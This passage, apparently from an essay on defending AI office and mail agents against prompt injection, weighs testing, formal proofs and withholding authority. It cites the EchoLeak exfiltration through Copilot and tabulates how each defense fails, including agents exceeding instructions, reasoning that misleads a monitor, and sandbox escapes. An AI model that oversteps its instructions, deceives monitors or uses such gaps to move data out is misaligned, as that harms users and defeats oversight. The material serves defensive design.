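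Testing also requires many more scenarios when the acceptable failure rate is very low. The mail assistant needed 299 scenarios without a failure to support a claim that it fails less than 1% of the time. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million, with the same 95% confidence, it would need about three million. Even then, the result would apply only if future use resembled the tests, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create situations that nobody has tested.

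Some properties of the mail assistant are simple enough to prove. An engineer could specify that no attachment leaves the company without the manager's approval, model the few functions that can send data, and check every path through the code. Proving that no summary misleads the manager is much harder, because the specification would have to define "misleads" and the world model would have to predict what she believes after reading the summary. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even "harm" is difficult to define formally.

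A proof is also only as good as its world model. EchoLeak got data out of Microsoft's Copilot through a preview service that belonged to a trusted domain. A model of Copilot that left out this service could have produced a valid proof for an unsafe product. If the proof limits the chance of failure to $\varepsilon$ when the world model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong in some important way is $\delta$, then

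$$P(\text{failure}) \le \varepsilon + \delta.$$

With $\delta = 2\%$, even a perfect proof supports only the claim that the risk is at most 2%. Dalrymple and colleagues would reduce this problem by using several world models and overestimating possible harms where possible. Their definition still requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. That seems far more practical for enforcing a payment limit than for an agent that does general office work.

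### Withholding authority

A company can also decline to give an agent the power to do serious harm. ASD's ACSC and its partners, for example, advised using agents only for low-risk tasks. Limiting agents this way is the quickest of these alternatives to adopt, and it doesn't require the company to understand the model.

Withholding authority from an agent limits the work it can do. A finance manager whose assistant can't send mail has to send every reply herself, even during her flight. Withholding authority also gets harder to sustain as models improve, because a model that has made no mistakes for months looks ready for more access. If 0.2% of attacks succeed, an assistant that faces 100 of them has about an 82% chance of a clean record. The company could expand the assistant's access because of that record and discover the failure only when an attack can do more harm.

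For the mail assistant, the security mindset, formal methods and withholding authority often lead to the same change. Letting the assistant write only drafts removes an assumption, gives the engineer a property to prove and withholds a dangerous power. The three approaches differ once the company wants the assistant to answer unfamiliar questions by itself. The security mindset and formal methods then require designs that don't yet exist for most such work, and withholding authority means not offering the feature. Of these approaches, only finding and fixing lets the company offer the feature now, but the company has to accept the failures that remain.

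### What each fix depends on

| Fix | What it relies on | When it would stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Training against injections | New attacks resemble those in training, and the model tries to follow its instructions | An attacker finds a different kind of attack, or the model pursues its task past its instructions |
| Marking untrusted text | The model treats marked text as data | The text still influences the model, or the bad decision didn't come from the text |
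| Filtering inputs | The attack is recognisable in the text | The attack reads like ordinary mail, or there is no attacker |
| Classifying actions | A harmful call looks harmful given what the user asked for | Each step looks acceptable but the sequence does harm |
| Monitoring the model's reasoning | The reasoning reflects what the model is doing | The reasoning is misleading and persuades the monitor |
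| Separating planner and reader | The planner can choose safe steps without reading outside text | The task depends on what the text says, or the planner makes a harmful choice that policy allows |
| Narrow tools and short-lived credentials | The permitted actions can do little damage | Users' demands lead the company to grant broader access |
| Sandbox | The boundary has no flaw the agent can use | The agent finds a flaw, or a permitted connection carries data out |
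| List of allowed destinations | No listed destination passes data to outsiders | A domain changes hands, or a trusted service forwards requests |
| Human approval | The person has the facts, the time and the knowledge to judge | Requests become too frequent or technical, or hide their combined effect |
| Monitoring and repair after release | Failures leave traces and the company can recover from them | A failure stays hidden, or the first one is irreversible |
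| Formal proof | The world model and the specification cover everything that matters | The model omits a route, or the specification omits a harm |
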